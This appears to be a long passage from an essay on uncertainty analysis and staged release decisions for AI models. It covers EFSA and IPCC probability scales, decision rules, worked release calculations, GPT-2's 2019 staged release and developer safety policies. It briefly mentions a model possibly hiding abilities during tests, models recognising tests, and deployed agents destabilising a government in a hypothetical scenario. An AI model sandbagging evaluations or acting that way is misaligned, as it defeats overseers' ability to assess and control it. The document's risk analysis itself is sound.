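Comparing the lists of two groups that searched separately can give a rough idea of how many hazards both missed. Suppose one group finds 20 hazards and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's hazards, so it may have found half of all hazards, which suggests a total of 30. The two lists contain 25 different hazards, leaving about five that neither group found. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. For hazards, the estimate will usually be too low, because both groups tend to find the obvious ones and miss the obscure ones.

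### Quantifying some doubts and listing the rest

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a strict method for separating uncertainties that assessors can quantify from those they can't. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson et al., 2018) makes assessors responsible for analysing uncertainty and leaves decision-makers to settle what it means for the decision.

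Assessors first list everything that limits their knowledge and pick out the doubts that matter most. They then define the question precisely enough that a study could in principle settle it. For example, "Is the filter safe?" is too vague, so they might instead ask "Will more than ten people get dangerous help despite the filter in the first year?"

Next, assessors express their answer as a probability, which can be approximate. EFSA's scale has nine ranges, from "almost impossible" (0–1%) to "almost certain" (99–100%). An assessor who is very unsure can start with the whole scale and cross out the ranges that the evidence makes implausible. If they can't cross out any, they report the answer as inconclusive or unknown.

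Assessors can combine approximate probabilities without knowing how the doubts are related. Suppose they see less than a 10% chance that more than 1,000 people will attack the filter, and less than a 5% chance that more than 1% of attackers will succeed. More than ten attacks can succeed only if at least one of these happens, so the chance of more than ten successes is below 10% + 5% = 15%. This holds even if a weak filter attracts more attackers.

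Some doubts will remain outside the calculation. Benford and colleagues want assessors to list each one and explain which part of the assessment it affects, what causes it, why they couldn't quantify it, what they assumed about it and how someone could reduce it. They forbid words such as "negligible", "minor" or "unlikely" in this list. An assessor who can honestly call a doubt minor knows something about its size and should include it in the probability.

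The result then depends on the stated assumptions. In the filter example, the assessors might write "below 15%, assuming that the model behaves in use as it did in tests". If they wrote only "below 15%", they would still be making that assumption, but readers would not see it.

The ban on reassuring adjectives is probably the most useful part of the method for AI developers, because it takes no extra work and stops them from dismissing a doubt without evidence. But it also means the list doesn't help a decision-maker tell a serious doubt from a trivial one. A tired team could also put every difficult question on the list and quantify only the easy ones.

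### Rating the evidence behind a number

Two teams can both estimate that 1% of attacks will succeed, one after months of tests by skilled attackers and the other after a short meeting. In *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*, Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) write a probability as P(A|K), where A is the event and K is the knowledge behind the estimate. The probability can be the same whether K includes good data and reliable models or consists mostly of assumptions, so Flage and colleagues want decision-makers to receive a description of K along with the probability.

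A simple way to record uncertainty that has no number is to rate the strength of the knowledge as weak, moderate or strong. The slides *representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context* list five criteria: reasonable assumptions, plenty of reliable data, agreement among experts from different schools, a good understanding of the phenomena, and a thorough examination of the knowledge itself. In Terje Aven's scheme, knowledge counts as strong only if it does well on all the criteria. The slides also recommend assessing what would happen if each assumption were wrong.

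*Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) applies this thinking to risk matrices. In the Codex table, for example, biased code and repeated bugs both ended at 2C. A rating of "weak" beside each would have shown managers that no measurement supported the improvement from 2B. The rating does not correct the matrix's arithmetic, and its value is not settled. *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile* (Taarup, 2025) calls for more debate on how well such ratings work in national risk reports.

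The IPCC uses two scales to describe uncertainty. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, reserve likelihood words for findings with an estimated probability. Confidence is a separate judgement of how far to trust a finding, from "very low" to "very high". Report authors base it on the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and expert agreement (low, medium or high), and readers should not treat it as a probability. Report authors must not write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

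EFSA adapted its probability scale from the IPCC's, but the two give some words different meanings.

| Term | IPCC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 90–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 10–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–10% |

A hazard with a 3% chance of occurring is "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale and "extremely unlikely" on EFSA's. If a developer uses these terms without giving the probabilities, readers have to guess which scale it meant.

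Mastrandrea and colleagues also describe levels of precision. At the lowest level, authors can only describe the evidence and the level of agreement. At higher levels, they can tell whether something will rise or fall, then give its order of magnitude, then a range, then a probability, and finally a full distribution. Many AI hazards are probably at one of the lower levels. A team might be confident that publishing weights would increase misuse but have no idea whether misuse would double or grow tenfold. The direction is still worth recording because it can be enough to rank two options.

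The NUSAP system, which stands for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree, gives the most detail. The first three are familiar from any measurement. Assessment is an expert's judgement of how reliable the number is, and pedigree is a set of scores for how it was produced. In *Toward a Synthesis of Qualitative and Quantitative Uncertainty Assessment*, van der Sluijs, Kloprogge and colleagues tried the system on Dutch estimates of how much solvent evaporates from paint. Their total for 1998 was 52 kilotonnes, with a 95% range of about ±15%.

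Each input received a score from 0 to 4 on four criteria. The first, "proxy", measures how closely the available figure matches the quantity of interest. On the second, "empirical", a 4 means large samples of direct measurements and a 1 means an educated guess. The other two cover the quality of the method and whether anyone had checked the result independently.

| Input | Proxy | Empirical basis | Method | Validation | Strength |
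|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of do-it-yourself paint | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 0.8 |
| Solvent content of imported paint | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Thinner used by do-it-yourself painters | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |

Strength is the average score divided by 4. For thinner, that is (1 + 1 + 2 + 0) ÷ 16 = 0.25. The team then plotted each input's strength against its contribution to the uncertainty in the total. The most serious problem was the solvent content of imported paint, which had weak evidence and a large effect on the total. Thinner used by do-it-yourself painters had weaker evidence, but the team did not single it out. The interviews also revealed five disputable assumptions and 15 sources of error, which a range of ±15% would not have shown.

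A developer could plot its own inputs in the same way to decide what to test next. But averaging the scores can hide a low one. An input with scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 has a strength of 0.75 even if nobody has ever checked it. In a later study of an energy model, van der Sluijs and colleagues plotted the lowest and highest score that experts gave on each criterion, which showed where the experts disagreed instead of averaging their opinions.

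Requiring a format can also exclude information that doesn't fit it. *Uncertainty* describes how the IPCC's "key findings" favour knowledge that authors can express on the IPCC's scales, at the expense of some social science and Indigenous knowledge. Saudi Arabia's delegation exploited the format at the 2021 meeting to approve a report summary, slowing the meeting by repeatedly challenging statements that lacked calibrated language or numbers. Someone who wants a release to go ahead could similarly demand a number for every objection, knowing that the objectors don't have one.

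### Borrowing from medicines regulators

The European Medicines Agency includes an "effects table" in its assessments of new medicines. Each row covers one favourable or unfavourable effect. The columns give a short description, a unit, the results for the treatment and control groups, and the uncertainties and strength of the evidence. Readers therefore see the doubts about a result beside the result.

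The US Food and Drug Administration assesses new drugs using a grid with four rows, for the condition, current treatment options, benefit, and risk and risk management. For each row, reviewers fill in two columns, "evidence and uncertainties" and "conclusions and reasons", so a reader can accept one and dispute the other. In the row on current treatments, reviewers describe what patients would have without the new drug, which serves as a baseline.

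The two forms work well together. In the example of the model that finds software flaws, the row for serious misuse incidents had only a number for each option. The table below expands that row by giving each option a row of its own, with the European columns first and the American "conclusions and reasons" last. The details are invented.

| Column | Entry for serious misuse incidents |
|---|---|
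| Description | Break-ins that would have failed without the model's help |
| Unit | Incidents in the first year |
| Filtered public service | 2 (range 0.5 to 8) |
| Vetted partners | 1 (range 0.25 to 4) |
| Uncertainties and strength of evidence | Weak. All 300 attempts to beat the filter failed, but the testers had no time to adapt. Nobody knows how many criminals will try; this affects both options, so the ranking is firmer than the totals. Not assessed: prompts in languages other than English. Not quantified: whether the model hid abilities during tests. The estimates assume that it did not. |
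| Conclusions and reasons | Begin with vetted partners. The public service would allow 4,000 more repairs, but the team first wants tests by attackers who have several weeks. |

The developer would need a similar entry for repairs, or its table would cast more doubt on the risks than on the benefits. Many of the figures medicines regulators use come from controlled trials, whereas most of an AI developer's figures are forecasts. Adopting the regulators' format won't change that, so the uncertainties column will be longer and matter more in an AI release table.

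### Choosing without probabilities

The developer may not know how many capable attackers there will be, or whether its testers missed a dangerous ability, but it can still estimate how each option would turn out in each case. The invented scores below combine repairs and incidents, and holding the model back scores zero.

| Option | Few capable attackers | Many capable attackers | Testers missed a dangerous ability |
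|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vetted partners | 45 | 30 | −10 |
| Filtered public service | 80 | 10 | −40 |
| Downloadable weights | 100 | −50 | −200 |

A cautious developer might compare only the lowest score in each row and choose the option whose lowest score is highest. Under that rule, the developer would hold the model back, which scores 0 at worst.

The least-regret rule defines an option's regret in a scenario as the gap between its score and the best score that any option achieves in that scenario. If there are few capable attackers, the best score is 100 and the vetted-partners option scores 45, so its regret is 55. The rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

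| Option | Few attackers | Many attackers | Missed ability | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 100 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Vetted partners | 55 | 0 | 10 | 55 |
| Filtered public service | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Downloadable weights | 0 | 80 | 200 | 200 |

This time the public service ranks first. A third developer might want an option that does reasonably well across scenarios, and set a target of at least 20 points. Release to vetted partners meets that target in two scenarios, the public service and downloadable weights each meet it in one, and holding meets it in none, so this developer would choose vetted partners.

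Precaution means acting against serious or irreversible harm before there is proof that it will happen. A mild form rules out downloadable weights, because the developer could never recall them, and leaves the choice among the other three options to another rule. A strict form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to release the model, and the developer withholds the model until tests have excluded dangerous abilities. Since no test can exclude every such ability, the strict form could delay a release, and the repairs it would bring, forever.

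None of these rules needs a probability, but each depends on choices that can matter just as much:

- If the team leaves out the scenario of a missed ability, vetted partners have the best worst case (30), and holding no longer wins.
- If it removes downloadable weights, the largest regret falls to 35 for vetted partners and stays at 40 for the public service, so the partners win.
- If it lowers the target from 20 points to 0, holding is the only option that meets it in every scenario.

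The worst-case rule also gives a one-in-a-million disaster the same influence as a likely one. A team that uses any of these rules should settle the scenarios, options and target before it calculates the results. Trying several rules takes little work, and an option that ranks first under all of them is a safer choice than one that ranks first under only one.

### How readers understand uncertain statements

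Careful wording is of little use if readers misunderstand it. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 people what the probability words meant in 13 sentences from an IPCC report. The answers often conflicted with the IPCC's definitions, even when participants could consult them, and varied with people's views on global warming.

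Budescu and colleagues later repeated the work with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers generally interpreted the words as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, giving "very likely" too low a value and "very unlikely" too high a value. Printing the numerical range beside the word brought their answers closer to the intended meaning. This supports EFSA's rule that assessors should always give the range, as in "likely (66–90% probability)".

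Mastrandrea and colleagues also cite evidence that readers interpret a likelihood word differently depending on the size of the consequences. "Unlikely" could therefore suggest different probabilities in a row about spelling mistakes and a row about weapons. They also point out that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both figures.

Admitting doubt may reduce trust in developers less than they might fear. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) report five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly. Verbal statements of uncertainty caused most of the decrease, and numerical ranges caused little.

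These results support giving ranges rather than vague warnings, and they undermine one excuse for leaving doubts out. They are less informative about the people who make release decisions, because the participants were members of the public reading short statements about subjects such as immigration and climate. A manager reading a 40-row table under a deadline might skip the uncertainty column. The public might also judge a company more harshly when it is assessing its own product.

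### Should every doubt get a probability?

Some statisticians, including Dennis Lindley and Anthony O'Hagan, hold that probability is the only measure of uncertainty anyone needs. On this view, an analyst who gives an event a 30% probability is as unsure about it as about drawing a red ball from an urn in which 30% of the balls are red, and any event can be given a probability by comparing it with such a draw. Lindley and O'Hagan accept that the probabilities people give are imprecise, but they blame the methods used to elicit them and want to improve those methods.

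Flage and colleagues think it is reasonable to express uncertainty only as probabilities when the same person assesses the risk and makes the decision, because that person knows what the probabilities are based on. Usually, different people do these two jobs. Suppose an unknown quantity can take any whole value from 1 to 5, and an analyst who knows almost nothing about it gives each value a 20% chance. Someone who had watched a fair five-sided die land thousands of times would give the same probabilities for the next roll. A manager who received only the probabilities couldn't tell whether they were based on ignorance or experience.

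Assessors could give a range of probabilities instead, but Flage and colleagues see problems with this. Experts may find it no easier to agree on the ends of a range than on a single figure, and a range wide enough to satisfy everyone may be useless. Many risk analysts also object that the alternatives to ordinary probability lack a clear interpretation like the urn comparison.

Benford and colleagues largely favor quantifying risks. In response to concerns about false precision, they tell experts to widen any estimate that feels too exact. They also argue that experts can quantify any well-defined question if they have some relevant evidence. Both conditions can fail for AI. Ziosi and colleagues give discrimination and human-rights harms as examples of risks that are hard to capture in clear estimates, and loss of control as one with no relevant historical data. They also warn that a simple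 score can lead people to stop looking for other ways harm could occur.

Some of this disagreement disappears once the developer asks which decision the number will inform. In the table of scores, the public service scores 35 points higher than vetted partners if there are few capable attackers, 20 points lower if there are many, and 30 points lower if testers missed a dangerous ability. However the remaining probability is divided, a developer that wants the best average result should prefer the public service if the chance of few capable attackers is above 46%, and the partners if it is below 36%. An expert who can't say whether that chance is 60% or 90% can still settle the choice between these two options, because both estimates are above 46%.

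The calculation also makes it harder for a developer to avoid judging how likely it is that there are few capable attackers. A developer that launches the public service because it expects better results than from the partner programme is acting as if that chance is at least 36%. If it chose the public service to minimise regret instead of to maximise the average result, it should say so and defend that rule.

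People who favor numerical probabilities seem to have the better case for well-defined events, as long as the developer prints the basis of each probability beside it. Their case is weaker for something like a gradual loss of public trust, where a percentage means little until somebody decides what to measure. Numbers are also useful in a staged release because the developer can check some of them before the next gate. For example, a team that gives an 80% chance of fewer than five incidents during the partner trial will find out within months whether that happened, whereas no number of incidents could contradict a rating of "low confidence".

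## Comparing plans that unfold in stages

The four-option table for the flaw-finding model treats each option as if the developer would keep to it for a year. In practice, the developer is usually choosing the first step of a plan, such as "vetted partners for two months, then everyone unless a warning appears". The value of that first step depends on what the developer could learn from it and whether the developer would act on that information, but the table does not include either factor because it covers only incidents and repairs.

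Four extra entries supply most of what is missing. The details below are invented.

| Entry | Vetted partners | Filtered public service | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence expected | Two months of logs from 50 firms, and reports from paid attackers | Logs from all users | Whatever outsiders choose to report |
| Trigger for stopping | One confirmed misuse, or one reusable way past the filter | Three confirmed break-ins in a month | None, because stopping is impossible |
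| Time to notice and withdraw | Two weeks | Three months | Never complete |
| Harm meanwhile, if safeguards are inadequate | Slight | Three months' worth at full scale | All of it, for as long as copies exist |

The time needed to withdraw a deployment includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do and carrying out the decision. The public documents that Carlucci and colleagues examined did not name anyone with the authority to scale a deployment back, which could slow the decision.

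A developer that needs to stop can restrict a model instead of switching it off completely. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists milder measures for hosted models, such as blocking certain users, limiting how often people can send requests, removing a feature and banning a use. In one of its scenarios, a company raises its request limit and customers start running the model as an autonomous agent. Journalists then discover that some of these agents are destabilising a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers, such as emergency services, whose work would be dangerous to interrupt. It can do this quickly because it agreed on the response in advance.

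### The value of a partner stage

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its safeguards are inadequate. On a scale that combines benefits and harms, immediate public release is worth 10 points if the safeguards are adequate and −60 if they are not. The expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the developer should not release the model to the public now.

The developer could first release to vetted partners. That stage is worth 2 points in itself, but the delay reduces the value of a later successful public release from 10 points to 7. During the stage, an alarm sounds in 80% of cases where the safeguards are inadequate and 10% of cases where they are fine. The developer proceeds to public release only if no alarm sounds.

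| Safeguards | Alarm | Probability | Value of the next step | Contribution to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | No | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 7 | 5.04 |
| Adequate | Yes | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0 (no release) | 0 |
| Inadequate | No | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | −60 | −2.40 |
| Inadequate | Yes | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0 (no release) | 0 |

The second step adds 2.64 points, which brings the whole plan to 4.64.

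| Plan | Average value |
|---|---|
| Hold | 0 |
| Public release now | −4 |
| Partners, then everyone on a fixed date | −4.4 |
| Partners only | 2 |
| Partners, then everyone unless an alarm sounds | 4.64 |

The fixed-date plan has the same partner stage and the same alarm as the best plan, yet it does worse than releasing at once, because the developer loses the benefits of an earlier release and then ignores the evidence gathered during the delay. A company that has already announced its launch date may be following this plan without realising it.

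Even a perfect alarm would raise the value of the second step only to 0.8 × 7 = 5.6 points. Better tests during the partner stage are therefore worth at most about 3 points to the developer.

The alarm also has to catch enough of the bad cases. If it catches a share *c* of them, the second step is worth 5.04 − 12 × (1 − *c*), which is positive only if *c* is above 58%. Below that, the developer should stay with its partners even if nothing goes wrong.

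The developer can tolerate fairly frequent false alarms here, because blocking a good release loses 7 points while letting a bad one through loses 60. A more sensitive alarm that catches 95% of bad cases but also sounds in 40% of good ones makes the second step worth 3.36 − 0.60 = 2.76 points, slightly more than with the less sensitive alarm.

### What a quiet stage proves

With an alarm that catches 80% of bad cases, two months without an alarm lower the chance that the safeguards are inadequate from 20% to about 5% (0.04 ÷ 0.76). Public release is worthwhile once that chance is below about 10%, so the developer can go ahead.

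But vetted partners are mostly professionals with contracts to lose, and they know the developer can read their logs, so few of them will spend a weekend trying to get past the filter. If the stage would catch only 30% of bad cases, the chance of a bad case after two quiet months is about 16%, and going ahead then loses about 3.9 points on average. The logs would look the same whether partners tried hard to break the safeguards or barely tried, so the team has to estimate the catch rate before the stage starts and write down its reasons.

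Scale matters as well as behaviour. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models a world in which the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of full use that the technology has reached. If the initial chance of harm is μ and use reaches a share *x* without any sign of it, the chance falls to:

μ(1 − *x*) ÷ [μ(1 − *x*) + 1 − μ]

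If the chance starts at 20%, a trial at 1% of full scale in which no problems appear lowers it to only 19.8%, and such a trial at half scale lowers it to 11%. These estimates are too high for common faults, which a few hundred users would find within days. They are probably too low for faults that only a determined attacker would look for, since adding well-behaved users does little to reveal those.

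The obvious remedy is to pay skilled attackers to join the stage. Choosing early users differently may also help. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends letting a neutral board decide who gets early access, partly to bring in a wider range of uses. If the developer decides instead, auditors might appear to risk losing access by publishing unflattering results. The developer also can't easily tell whether partners who report no problems found none or chose not to report them.

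Some harms, such as the effects of relying on a chatbot for companionship, also take longer to appear than a short trial lasts. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) proposes that providers state which outputs, patterns of use, groups of people and follow-up periods their evidence covers. A cell that reads "no harm found in 50 firms over two months" would supply most of this information, and it makes a much narrower claim than "no harm found".

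### Irreversible steps and the value of keeping options open

The −60 in the example is the loss from a bad public release that runs for a year and does 5 points of harm a month. If the developer can notice the problem and withdraw the service within three months, the loss is only 15. Immediate release is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 points, and the partner-first plan is worth 2 + 5.04 − 0.04 × 15 = 6.44. Starting with partners is still better, but its lead shrinks from 8.64 points to 1.44. For downloadable weights, the lead stays at 8.64 or grows, because the harm does not end after a year.

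Option value is economists' term for the benefit of being able to decide later, with more information. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how companies adopt AI, shows that option value grows with uncertainty. Suppose the outcomes of immediate release were 20 and −100 instead of 10 and −60. The average would still be −4. If the later gain also doubled, from 7 to 14, the step after the partner stage would be worth 6.08 points instead of 2.64, because the developer would avoid most of the larger loss and keep most of the larger gain.

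A developer has a reason to take reversible steps first. It can offer a hosted service and publish the weights a year later, but it can't regain control of the weights after publishing them. It should also allow for a reversible step becoming permanent by accident, as happened when Stable Diffusion's weights leaked.

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to go slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that society learns about a technology's dangers over time, however widely people use it, and that some industries could not stop using it after a disaster. In their model, it is best to adopt the technology gradually and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. It can be best to adopt a more powerful technology more slowly, because its potential for damage grows with its abilities.

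Gans reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that people learn about harms only by using the technology. Suppose the 10 points or −60 points recur every year, and a year of full public use reveals which it is. If the developer can withdraw the model after the first year, immediate release has an expected value of −4 in that year and 0.8 × 10 = 8 in the next. The total is 4, so the expected first-year loss is worth accepting for the information. If the developer cannot withdraw the model, the total is −8. Gans agrees that irreversibility is a reason for caution, though some early use can still be worthwhile.

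The right assumption depends on the hazard. In a laboratory, skilled testers can check whether a model gives help with weapons, without exposing the public. Over-reliance on a chatbot's advice shows up only in use, and possibly only after years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning, and for side effects that appear only after a technology has been in wide use for some time. If the regulator knows less than the developer and can't be sure of the developer's motives, the policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the technology may spread in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The developer may go more slowly than the cap. For a single company, the nearest equivalent is probably a limit on the number of users at each stage.

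### Giving defenders a head start

The order in which groups get access can be valuable even if the developer learns nothing from it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a race between defenders and attackers over software flaws. Defenders have to find a flaw, build a repair, test it and ship it, then wait about nine weeks for everyone to install it. Attackers only have to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, and they can also work backwards from a published repair.

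A better model speeds up both attackers and defenders, but attackers have fewer steps to complete. When Landolt and colleagues switched both sides from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, and defenders were hardly better off. Withholding the new model from everyone doesn't give defenders an advantage either. Giving it to defenders 24 weeks before attackers got it lowered the frequency to 0.27.

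Across four pairs of successive models, early access for defenders was the best plan in 80% to 95% of simulations with varied estimates of the models' abilities. The length of the head start is much less certain, at 12 weeks when the race involved one flaw and 24 when it involved two. The ability estimates came from five simulated experts, all running on the same language model, and the authors chose the penalty for delay themselves. The simulations also assume that no defender passes its access on to an attacker. They support listing "defenders first" as a separate plan in the table, but not copying the simulated dates.

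### The GPT-2 release of 2019

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but withheld it and published a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company was concerned people would use the large model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It did not adopt what it called staged release until May, when it began publishing larger versions one at a time while sharing the largest ones with research partners.

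| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the published model | Evidence or argument at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Fear of misuse at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Readers rated the text only slightly more credible than the 774-million version's (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10) |

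In its May release decision, OpenAI also considered how easily people could get coherent text from each version, how much demand there was for good uses, and what uses of the model it had observed. It couldn't observe some uses, so it asked experts to infer what those might be.

By November, OpenAI had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. Someone who ran GPT-2 on their own computer to write propaganda had no reason to report it, so nobody knows what share of misuse OpenAI's monitoring would have caught.

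OpenAI could never recall the weights it published at each stage, so it could only decide whether to publish the next size up. The public evidence for each decision was therefore also limited to weaker models than the one under discussion. The partners' studies of the full model partly filled this gap, and the small difference in credibility between the output of the two largest versions made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest.

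The plan had no clear trigger for stopping. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but did not say how serious these would have to be. One partner, a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute, then showed that extremist groups could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI had also said in August that a usable detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, which OpenAI considered too low for use without other checks, but the company still released the model. This may well have been the right decision, but outsiders had no standard set beforehand to check it against.

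The most damaging objection was that others could build the same thing. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience of language modelling reproduced many of GPT-2's results with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They published their model's weights, partly because they thought large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text. In *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), Cohen said that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

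OpenAI had expected this from the start. It hoped to limit who could publish such a model at first and give researchers time to discuss the implications. It gained about six months. The last stage is harder to defend as a safety measure, because a comparable model was public by the end of August and OpenAI waited until November. OpenAI said it kept to its original schedule, even though others had released larger models, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought staging was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy but might set a useful precedent. Anthropic later released Claude Mythos Preview, which was much harder to reproduce, to partners first.

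### How gates fail

A team with a good plan can still make the wrong decision at the next gate, and a common reason is that it hasn't updated the table after the facts have changed. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) simulates regulators that choose market rules while companies release new models. After 43% to 53% of releases, the rule the regulator had chosen was no longer the best one. The simulations used simple bargaining and trade games, so the percentages don't carry over to safety decisions, but there too a rival's release can change the best choice even if the developer's own model stays the same. A developer can guard against this by listing the events that require an update, such as a new way past the filter, a comparable public model or a leak. GPT-2 shows that an update can favour a faster release as well as a slower one.

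Another failure is moving the threshold through changes that can each seem reasonable. Suppose the team decides during the partner stage not to count one ambiguous misuse, and then to ignore a way past the filter because only an expert could find it. The alarm might then catch 50% of bad cases instead of 80%, and sound in 5% of good ones instead of 10%. The second step would be worth 5.32 − 6 = −0.68 points, so the developer would do better to stop after the partner stage. Some changes are legitimate, because a team can learn that its alarm measures the wrong thing. A fair test is whether the team would have made the same change if the results had been good.

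Koh and Sanguanmoo study whether a regulator will still want to follow its own rule when the time comes. Among the policies that do best in the worst case, their adjustable cap is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace later. This result comes from an abstract model in which the regulator acts in society's interest. A company at a gate also has investors and customers to satisfy, so it would probably need someone outside the product team to hold it to its trigger.

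Developers also tend to become more committed to a launch as they spend more on it, and stopping becomes harder to explain to the board. In the example, an alarm raises the chance that the safeguards are inadequate to two in three, and going ahead would then lose about 38 points on average. That expected loss is the same whether the developer has spent $1 million or $1 billion on the launch, because stopping wouldn't recover the money.

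The table should also include the other downsides of stopping. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company that withdraws a model disrupts its customers and may also damage its reputation, face legal claims and lose ground to less careful rivals. They suggest agreeing on possible restrictions with customers in advance and arranging a fallback service. These measures make stopping less damaging, so they raise the value of every plan that includes a trigger.

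*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers another way to keep past spending out of the decision. In its example, a fictional robot company asks at the gate whether the prospects justify spending more on safety controls and evidence, and leaves the deployment decision to a later gate. The company also records that a decision to halt the safety work is reversible. Managers can then turn down further spending without declaring the whole project a failure.

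Too much caution is also a failure. While the flaw-finding model stays with 50 partners, other maintainers cannot use it, and some of the flaws they would have fixed remain open to attack. In the worked example, immediate release is better than a partner stage if the chance of inadequate safeguards is below about 3%. If the chance is above about 34%, the developer should stay with partners even after two quiet months. A team that demands another trial whenever anyone has a doubt will sometimes delay release when the chance is below 3%, and the people who go without the repairs are unlikely to have a part in that decision.

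## What developers publish about their release choices

Outsiders rarely see how a developer compared its options before a release. Developers instead publish safety policies, periodic risk reports and system cards, which are long safety documents that accompany new models. Anthropic follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026) and explains its judgements in documents like its *Risk Report* of August 2026. OpenAI follows its *Preparedness Framework*, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how models move from research to release.

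| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Are alternatives named? | Some outcomes, such as a stronger model kept for internal use; the policy does not ask for rejected designs | Three stages, and one model held back in September 2026 |
| What are the common criteria? | Remaining risk for each threat | Capability thresholds, and whether safeguards are sufficient |
| Are the costs of mitigation stated? | Yes, in a separate report: delays and blocked work for legitimate users | Yes, in part: extra computing for monitoring, and delays to research |
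| Are benefits stated? | Yes, mostly for the company's work as a whole | In general terms |
| Are uncertainties stated? | Yes: a list of limitations, and a rating raised to allow for doubt | Yes, for individual results, such as signs that a model recognises tests |
| Who decides? | The chief executive and one senior officer, and in some cases the board and a trust | Company leaders, with an advisory group and a board committee |

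Both companies mainly ask whether one design is safe enough. Readers have to infer the alternatives from what the companies did next.

### What Anthropic has to put in a risk report

Anthropic's policy covers at least four threats: help with making known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with inventing new ones, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. For each threat, Anthropic has to describe its evidence and mitigations, then assess the "remaining absolute risk" (residual risk). It also gives an overall assessment and a risk-benefit determination, in which it explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks.

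A report does not have to describe the designs that Anthropic turned down, so it could cover every required item without showing whether a partner programme would have been safer than a public service. Anthropic may also analyse similar models together, which avoids repetition but could merge the analysis of two deployments of the same model, such as Fable and Mythos.

The reports are less useful for judging a particular release because Anthropic publishes them every three to six months, not at each launch. It announced Fable 5 in June 2026, and the August report described the situation as of 15 July. Anthropic has to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to publish one after deciding that the model poses significantly greater risks. Much of the risk-benefit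 determination therefore concerns models that people are already using.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then send the report to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that oversees the company's mission. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version. The Trust can request an outside review but did not request one for the August report, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR reviewed one section anyway, on terms that let Anthropic veto publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

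A full outside review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automated research. In Anthropic's example of normal progress, computing power and efficiency each improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, two years of that progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

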